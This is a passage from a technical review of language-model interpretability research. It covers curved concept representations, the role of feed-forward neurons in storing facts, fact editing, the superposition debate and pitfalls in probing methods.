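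So the models use the circle to identify the starting day. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B then adds ordinary numbers instead of rotating a circle. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

They located the sum at the last token of the prompt, around layer 18, and swapped it between tasks. When they patched the sum from a months question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12. The reverse patch, from "6+8=" into a months question, produced February. A probe for the circle of months at that position worked only from layers 22 to 25 onward, well after the addition.

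Circles do appear in the addition, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The numbers 4 and 14 share a point on the circle with period 10 but are on opposite sides of the circle with period 20, so a number can be identified from its positions on all the circles together. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on addition alone, and could use them to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to steer at ten times the usual radius, so other parts of the vector probably carry some of the same information.

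Llama has a circular representation of the months and uses it to recognise August, but it does the addition elsewhere, with a method it also uses for ordinary arithmetic. The shape of a concept therefore doesn't always reveal how a model calculates with it, although this result covers only one model and questions that count forwards.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces a curved representation from its construction to its use. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits.

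Researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged a language model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and within them the averages formed a long, twisting curve. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a straight line.

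To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers took a 42-character line on which the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the vector with the average for another character count changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting that part harmed the model's predictions of line breaks much more than its predictions of other tokens.

A curve helps the model compare two numbers. The attention heads involved form a query from the current character count c and a key from the line width w, which the model stores at the previous line break. If both were single numbers, their match score would be proportional to c × w, which keeps rising as the line gets longer and has no peak near the edge. Now suppose that the model places both on a circle, at angles θc and θw, and that the head rotates the count forward by a small amount θε. The match score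 is then

$$\cos\big(\theta(c + \varepsilon - w)\big)$$

This is highest when c = w − ε, just before the end of the line, whatever the width is. (The circle is a simplification of the real curve, but the heads do align the two curves with a small offset like this.)

One head's output is not enough to tell how many characters are left, because it is similar for 5 and 17. Several heads use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values that matter. The model then represents the characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so the last step needs only a linear boundary to separate words that fit from words that don't, even though the earlier steps rely on curvature.

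Gurnee and colleagues also explain why the curve needs so many dimensions. If 150 counts lay at equal steps along a ray, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, and normalisation would remove most of the difference. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart using vectors of about the same length.

Ten sparse features describe the same curve. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, the next at 45 to 65, and the strengths of the two or three active features give the position. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid, but found the comparison with the line width much easier to understand as a rotation than as interactions among many features. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, also examines features that rise and fall along the line.

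### Concepts as clouds that context moves

Weekdays and character counts have an obvious shape, but most concepts do not. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, describe concepts in a way that applies to any word. A word has a different vector in each context, so they treat its concept as a cloud of points. They treat a change of context as a field of displacements, with one arrow for each word:

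$$\phi(w, \tau) = r(w, \tau) - r(w, \tau_0)$$

Here r(w, τ) is the vector for word w in context τ, and τ₀ is the neutral prompt "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five other prompts direct attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general world knowledge.

Hu and colleagues used 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia families. For the clouds, they used 40 words, including "belief" and "carpet", each in 100 Wikipedia passages. They also compared the relationships among about 300 words within the same prompt and measured displacements for about 1,000 words.

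Hu and colleagues found that a prompt about sensory properties, for example, moves different words differently. Adding a single "sensory" vector would move them all by the same amount in the same direction. They conclude that no single direction dominates, because the main direction of variation accounts for only 7% to 15% of the variance. But this analysis subtracts the average displacement first, so it cannot show how much the words move together. They also measured the angle between the displacements and the average direction, which does show this. The angle is typically about 38 to 50 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. A single vector for each context is therefore a fair approximation, although it misses a lot about individual words.

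The variation it misses is partly systematic. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words stay closer to the average direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These patterns are consistent across models and layers, but each accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

Hu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to compare models whose vectors have different lengths and coordinates. This method makes a table of similarities between all pairs of items in each model and measures how well the two tables match, with 1 as a perfect match. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at matching depths, both for the clouds and for the relations between words. Scrambling the contexts lowered the match, and the models matched one another better than they matched word2vec and GloVe. Displacements also matched across models. Models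 with higher scores on the MMLU exam had displacements closer to those of Qwen2.5 32B (r = 0.78), while the correlation with model size was weaker and not significant (r = 0.31).

The most demanding test was to predict how a word moves in one model from how it moves in another. Hu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the words. For each of these, they measured in Qwen2.5 7B how similar its displacement was to those of the remaining words, and used the similarities as weights in the target model:

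$$\hat\phi_{\text{target}}(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi_{\text{target}}(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

Here $s_j$ is the cosine similarity between the displacements of $w$ and $w_j$ in Qwen. If "joy" moves like "grief" and unlike "hammer" in Qwen, the method predicts the displacement of "joy" in Llama mainly from that of "grief" there.

They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The predictions were clearly better than chance, both for how far a word moves and for how its direction differs from the average, while shuffled weights gave results near zero. This shows that the models share information about how individual words respond to context. The study did not include weights based on ordinary word similarity, such as word2vec's, which might also predict displacements well if words with similar meanings move in similar ways. It is therefore unclear how much of the shared information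 is specific to context.

### Meaning as a place among other meanings

Rotating a model's vectors and weights together doesn't change its behaviour, which suggests that a vector's meaning lies in its relations to other vectors. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends a version of this view, known as holism, as an account of how language models capture meaning. It holds that a word gets its meaning from how close it is to other words.

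The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists have no good way to compare meanings across systems, because a distance in one space gives no information about another. Grindrod answers that two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. Hu and colleagues' similarity tables suggest that such comparisons work in practice. But Khatir and colleagues' comparison of token embeddings showed only partial agreement by this standard.

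Sparse autoencoders seem to offer an alternative to holism. If a vector is a sum of features, perhaps "king" means what it does because it contains "masculine", "royal" and "leader", whatever its neighbours are. Grindrod has three main replies:

- Rebuilding something from parts does not show that the parts carry its meaning. One could print every English word, cut the paper into columns and rebuild words from shared columns, but the columns would mean nothing.
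- Actual features rarely look like basic ingredients of meaning. For "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature simply represents "grow" and its forms. Features in Gemma 2 2B include roofing materials and air conditioning systems.
- Larger dictionaries tend to split and merge features into more specific ones, which takes them further from basic meanings.

Grindrod therefore treats features, like words, as points in the network of similarities. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give another reason not to treat features as basic. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found that each spread curved concepts over many overlapping features. On the curve for years, for example, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. How an autoencoder divides a curve depends partly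 on its design, so a feature for one stretch of the curve need not be a unit of the model.

Curves also create a problem for Grindrod's network, which needs a countable set of points. There is always a third direction between any two, so Grindrod has to assume that most of the points in between mean nothing. This seems right for a point halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", but it is wrong for days of the week, since Engels and colleagues found that Mistral places "very late on Monday" between Monday and Tuesday. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, and a holist could replace the network with distances in a continuous space.

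Sparse features therefore do not refute holism. But a version of holism that is compatible with features, curves and directions predicts little about what a model will do, so it is better seen as an interpretation of these findings than as a rival explanation.

### A circle still lies in a plane

Defenders of the view that concepts are directions reply that every point on a circle is a weighted sum of two directions, so a linear probe can read both coordinates and a linear map can rotate them. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Bhalla and colleagues instead describe a vector as a sum of points on several shapes, which makes the linear representation hypothesis the special case where every shape is a ray.

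The two descriptions can fit the same vectors, but they differ on which vectors are meaningful. If a plane holds two independent concepts, any combination of coordinates should be meaningful, but if it holds a circle of days, most combinations are not days. Neither coordinate of a day means much alone, and Thursday and Friday, for example, have the same first coordinate, −0.90.

Steering can test this. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday in the example above is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle, where there is no day, while a path round the circle passes Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Probability moved from each value to the next along the curve, but on the straight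 line it jumped between values that are not neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated tokens. On average, the outputs on the straight path were 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those on the curved path.

Part of this advantage is built in, because the researchers fitted the curve through the average vectors for the values in between, and a path that passes close to the "Tuesday" average should produce "Tuesday". In a more informative reverse test, they chose a smooth sequence of normal outputs and searched for vectors that would produce it. These vectors followed the curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the fit (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the line. For ages, it was only 0.47, against 0.24.

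Broad measurements of curvature cannot establish that concepts are curved shapes. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimates that the contextual embeddings of six small models vary in only 1% to 3% as many dimensions as the embedding space has. This is consistent with a curved surface, but it does not identify any concept or show how the model uses it. Intervening on both the shape and the calculation would give better evidence, since the circle of months in Llama passes the first kind of test but fails the second.

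Researchers also do not know how many concepts are curved. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable circles, and could not tell whether there were no others or their method had missed them. Bhalla and colleagues searched for features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, and recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias, plus a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Most known examples are cycles or graded quantities, whose shapes researchers can guess in advance. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the geometric approach becomes much harder for concepts without an obvious scale.

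## The case that conceptual knowledge sits in feed-forward neurons

Directions and curves are patterns in the vectors a model computes while processing text, but the knowledge it gained in training must be stored in its weights. In a standard layer with d-dimensional vectors, the attention block has about 4d² weights and the feed-forward block about 8d². Feed-forward neurons therefore hold about two-thirds of the weights in the layers, which gives them most of the room for storing facts and associations.

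### What a neuron detects and what it adds

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron works as a small memory. Leaving out constant terms, the output of a feed-forward block is

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the vector that enters the block, kᵢ and vᵢ are the input and output weights of neuron i (its key and value), and f replaces negative numbers with zero. If the account is right, kᵢ should match a recognisable pattern in the text, and vᵢ should raise the scores of words that fit the pattern.

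To test the first half, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled ten neurons from each layer. For each neuron, they searched the training text for the 25 sentence openings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the openings shared, and found at least one for every neuron.

| Layer | Pattern | A text that activated the neuron |
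|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends with "substitutes" | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
| 6 | military, ends with "base" or "bases" | "Bombers flying missions to Rabaul and other Japanese bases" |
| 10 | being part of something | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 16 | television shows | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned the last word, and those in the upper layers mostly concerned the topic. Proietti and Lenci found no single direction that leads from a whole to its parts. The neuron in layer 10 can respond to text about membership without such a direction, but its response doesn't identify the parts of a particular object, such as a car.

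The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. For one neuron in layer 5, most of the texts ended in "press", in the sense of either pressing a button or holding a press conference, and a few were about news in general. The neuron could be described as having one function or three.

The second half of the account has weaker support. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to each value vector and checked whether its top token was the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched for 3.5% of neurons, far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority.

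In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the 30 tokens that a value vector promotes most have something in common, which is a looser test than predicting one exact word. In GPT-2, annotators could assign 37% of these tokens to a shared pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. One vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The annotators found no pattern for most of the GPT-2 tokens they examined, but they found the task hard and probably missed some patterns.

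The mathematics of softmax explains how such a vector acts on the prediction. Suppose that neuron i is active with strength m, and let e_w be the unembedding vector of word w. If we read off the probabilities just before and after the neuron's contribution, ignoring normalisation,

$$p_{\text{after}}(w) \propto p_{\text{before}}(w) \cdot e^{\,m\,(e_w \cdot v_i)}$$

If "tea" has a dot product of 0.5 with the value vector, "car" has a dot product of 0, and m is 2, the odds of "tea" against "car" rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. The dot products stay the same in every context, while m changes. On this view, the association between coffee, tea and soda is stored in the weights, and the context determines how strongly the model applies it.

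However, a single neuron rarely determines a layer's output. In the Wikipedia model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. In Tuomi's hot-dog example, the ten most important neurons supplied only about a tenth of the food meaning.

### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

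A model needs more than one lookup to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". When it processes "Tower", it has not yet reached the words that indicate a location. The vector at "in", where the model makes its prediction, contains nothing about the tower until attention moves that information there.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J complete sentences of this kind, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 sentences for each model, all of which it completed correctly. Applied to the Eiffel Tower, their account has three steps:

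1. At "Tower", the early feed-forward blocks add content related to the subject, which might include Paris, France and iron.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position, so that the vector at "in" indicates that a place should follow.
3. In later layers, attention heads at "in" use that information to extract "Paris" from the vector at "Tower".

The evidence for the order comes from blocking attention. Geva and colleagues set the match scores between two positions to minus infinity over a window of several layers, so that softmax gave them a weight of zero. When they blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

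For the first step, they applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, it included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so the added content can match the subject's region without being correct for the subject.

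Some of this content is already in the token embeddings. The best single token of a subject's name scored 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J. To find where the rest comes from, Geva and colleagues set the output of either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks to zero for ten consecutive layers, and concluded that the early feed-forward blocks are the main source. Hernandez and colleagues applied their linear maps for relations to the kind of enriched vector these blocks produce.

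The third step complicates the claim that all factual knowledge is in neurons. Attention heads did the extraction in about 70% of predictions, and Geva and colleagues found that these heads often map subjects to attributes in their own weights, so part of the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris may be stored there. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison of architectures, confirmed the role of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-type models but found that attention mattered more in models based on Qwen.

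### Tracing a fact and editing it

An earlier and more famous attempt to locate facts was *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced rank-one model editing (ROME). The paper first used causal tracing, which runs the model three times. The first run is normal, and the model answers "Paris" to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The second run adds random noise to the token embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so the model no longer gives that answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal vector from the first run, to see whether "Paris" comes back. Restoring the output of feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, had a large effect on recovering the answer.

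Meng and colleagues then changed the fact by editing one of those blocks. Let k now be the list of all neuron activations in the block at "Tower", and let W be the matrix that turns them into the block's output, Wk. The editor first finds an output v* that would make the model answer "Rome". The simplest change to W that produces it is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying W′ by k gives the required output v*, and any set of activations perpendicular to k produces the same output as before. ROME uses a weighted version that also limits changes to the outputs for activations common in ordinary text. The edits also worked when the fact was reworded, and they left most other facts unchanged.

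Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. They made edits at different layers and compared their success with the tracing results for the same facts. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little, so a successful edit is weak evidence that tracing had found where the fact was stored.

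Both results can be true because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose that by the time attention collects information from "Tower", layer 5 has added 2 to the score of "Paris", layer 6 has added 1, and layer 4 has added nothing. Tracing would pick out layer 5. But an edit that makes layer 4 add 4 to the score of "Rome" also changes the answer, because "Rome" then leads by 4 to 3. An edit can therefore work at any layer that can add enough to outweigh the existing contributions, even if tracing finds that the current answer doesn't depend on that layer.

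In this example, the weights that produced "Paris" are intact after the edit. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the original fact was stored at the edited layer or that the edit erased it.

### Why researchers turned to learned features

By the time Hase and colleagues published their results, many interpretability researchers had stopped treating neurons as the basic units of a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give three reasons for this change in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*: single neurons fired on unrelated inputs, representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

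The first reason had the most influence. The standard example became a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata also started an OpenAI project that used a language model to describe neurons, and only about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

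One explanation was superposition. If each neuron takes part in several features, labelling neurons one at a time won't work, so researchers trained sparse autoencoders to find the features instead.

But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated things, is separate from superposition, which is one explanation for it. A neuron can also look like a mixture because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on the post imagines someone who has never heard of entropy studying a neuron that measures it. The neuron's activity goes up when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the observer concludes that it responds to two unrelated things.

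### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Autoencoders also seemed to explain behaviour much more simply than neurons did. A circuit is a small set of internal units that accounts for a particular behaviour, and circuits made of autoencoder features needed far fewer units than circuits made of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this gap came from how researchers had compared the two.

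They tested the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

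where "nothing" means that all units have their average values. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the units inside the circuit, which should remove the preference.

Arora and colleagues first changed where they measured neurons, using each neuron's activation before the output weights spread it out. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward block, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the coordinates of the residual stream. One active neuron changes nearly all of those numbers, so its effect looks like thousands of separate ones. Measuring activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

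Arora and colleagues' second change was to rank units by importance with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients. Integrated gradients measures how sensitive m is to a unit at several points between two inputs and averages the results. It needs many passes through the model (ten in this study) and is noisy in deep networks. RelP needs one pass and treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear on each input.

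One such step in Llama is the function x · σ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope there is 1.09, so multiplying slope by input gives a credit of 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.88, so the credit is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, equal to the output. Integrated gradients also gives 1.76, but it has to average the slopes from 0 to 2.

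With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the neuron circuits were as small as those made of autoencoder features. A defender of autoencoders can answer that choosing between "is" and "are" in short template sentences is an easy case, and that 200 units is a lot for one grammatical distinction, though the second point applies equally to the autoencoder circuits.

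The researchers also asked the chat version of the same model a harder question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of any other group except "state" also changed the top answer.

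They then varied the strength of the most important neuron in the "say a capital" group on 50 such questions. In most of them, changing this one neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is strong evidence that some neurons have a clear role. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand for their descriptions, so the example is weaker evidence about the other 234. One of the "Dallas" neurons also has a description mainly about Houston, so even the selected neurons are not very specific.

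### Different causes, the same effect

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. Neurons in recent models are slightly more complicated than those in Geva and colleagues' account, because each has two sets of input weights, g and u. It adds

$$\text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\; v$$

where SiLU is the function x · σ(x) from the previous example. The first factor works as a gate, which is almost closed when g · x is strongly negative. The second can have either sign, so the same neuron can add v in one context and subtract it in another. Researchers call these two ends the neuron's poles.

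Shone and Dunlap interpreted the output vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires on a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, adding "John" both times. Judged only by the topics of these questions, the neuron would seem to have unrelated functions. An automatic description based on when it fires does not mention the name.

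The 1% figure doesn't measure how many unrelated situations can activate a neuron. It also depends on the J-lens, which could miss a contribution that doesn't correspond to any word.

The study also addresses the other two reasons for leaving neurons. An output vector kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to most other layers, so layers seem to largely share coordinates. Facts are spread out, since the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it. This supports a looser version of the key-value account, in which many neurons each add something relevant and no neuron holds the fact by itself.

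In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The Eiffel Tower edit has the same problem, because the old contribution can remain underneath the new one.

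### Was superposition a wrong diagnosis?

The boldest claims for neurons come from Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in showing that models can be understood. In his October 2026 essay on clean networks, Cammarata argues that the field, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early work. Almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger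 versions divided among several neurons. If networks combine unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have contained many arbitrary mixtures instead.

Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models develop through "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had unrelated jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He notes that these figures depend on what counts as "one thing". This is a serious weakness, because a broad enough definition of relatedness could connect almost any two patterns.

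The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more careful and acknowledges that some neurons respond to unrelated things. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

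Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. A second model, given only the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, which was unlikely to mention what the neuron detects, such as Colorado. A stricter test used the description to simulate the neuron's activity word by word when it was strongly active. Putting the simulated activity into the original model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron.

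Defenders of superposition can reasonably object that ignoring weak activations makes neurons look cleaner whether or not superposition is present. When a network packs several features into each neuron, interference mostly appears as weak activity. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, an inactive feature still gave a reading of −0.5. Goodfire can answer that the model barely needs the weak activations, but a 2.9% rise in average loss may hide larger damage on particular tasks.

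Some of the sparsity may also be specific to the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep on each token for their loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased.

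| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These models are all dense, so every token goes through the same neurons. The model Goodfire tested has one shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share of neurons kept rose from about 8% to 18%, or to 12% with a more efficient ranking. The counts suggest that 286,000 clear labels might still not add up to an explanation a person could follow, and Arora and colleagues had the same worry about circuits of a few hundred neurons. The counts do not show that neurons have several meanings.

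The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters, asks which documents Goodfire used and whether the results hold for gibberish, jailbreak prompts or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation would be most useful in those cases, because ordinary text often makes a neuron's label easy to guess.

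Older networks also give mixed support. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata can attribute some of this to AlexNet's dated architecture, but the result still counts against any claim that neural networks in general are clean.

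Part of the dispute is about what it means for a unit to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests that researchers use, including whether the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, and plays one causal role. The "John" neuron fails the first test and passes the last. Bricken and colleagues' raters mostly judged the inputs, while the 2026 studies give more weight to effects, so some of the improvement since 2023 comes from the change in test. Better tools and newer models probably also account for some of it.

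Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, a position between the two sides. Her reasons are that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that it is much more necessary in the residual stream. The sizes of real models support the second point. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 output vectors, which all share a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their output vectors could not all be perpendicular, so later layers would still have to pick out the relevant ones from an overlapping sum.

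## Does reading a concept from a vector show that the model uses it?

All five views rely partly on readouts, in which researchers train a probe, label a feature or describe a neuron, and take a good result as a sign that the model represents a concept. But the result may come from the tool instead of the model, and even a correct readout does not show that the model uses the information.

### When the probe learns the task itself

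A probe learns from labelled examples, and a flexible probe can memorise them as long as the model's vectors distinguish one word from another.

Suppose each word's vector is a single number, with owl at 2, hen at 1, cup at −1 and hat at −2. One probe labels everything above zero an animal, and another memorises a label for each word. Both get every word right in new sentences. If we replace the true labels with random ones, A for owl and cup and B for hen and hat, the memorising probe still gets all four right, but a probe with a single cut-off can get only three.

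Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo's vectors, with 45 possible tags, and for the control task they gave each word a random tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
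|---|---|---|---|
| Example: single cut-off | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| Example: memorised labels | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| ELMo: linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo: one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two ELMo probes are equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

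Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, even though it can be a noun or a verb, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell sharply with a random model, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

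Some newer studies design the control to rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe for predicting success on a task could have done well just by inferring a vector's position in the text, so the researchers shuffled the true labels among vectors at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

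### A dead salmon in the network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons, a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for studying language models produce similar false findings. In its opening example, a probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model whose weights are all random.

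A network with random weights still gives each word its own arbitrary vector, so a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative ones, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

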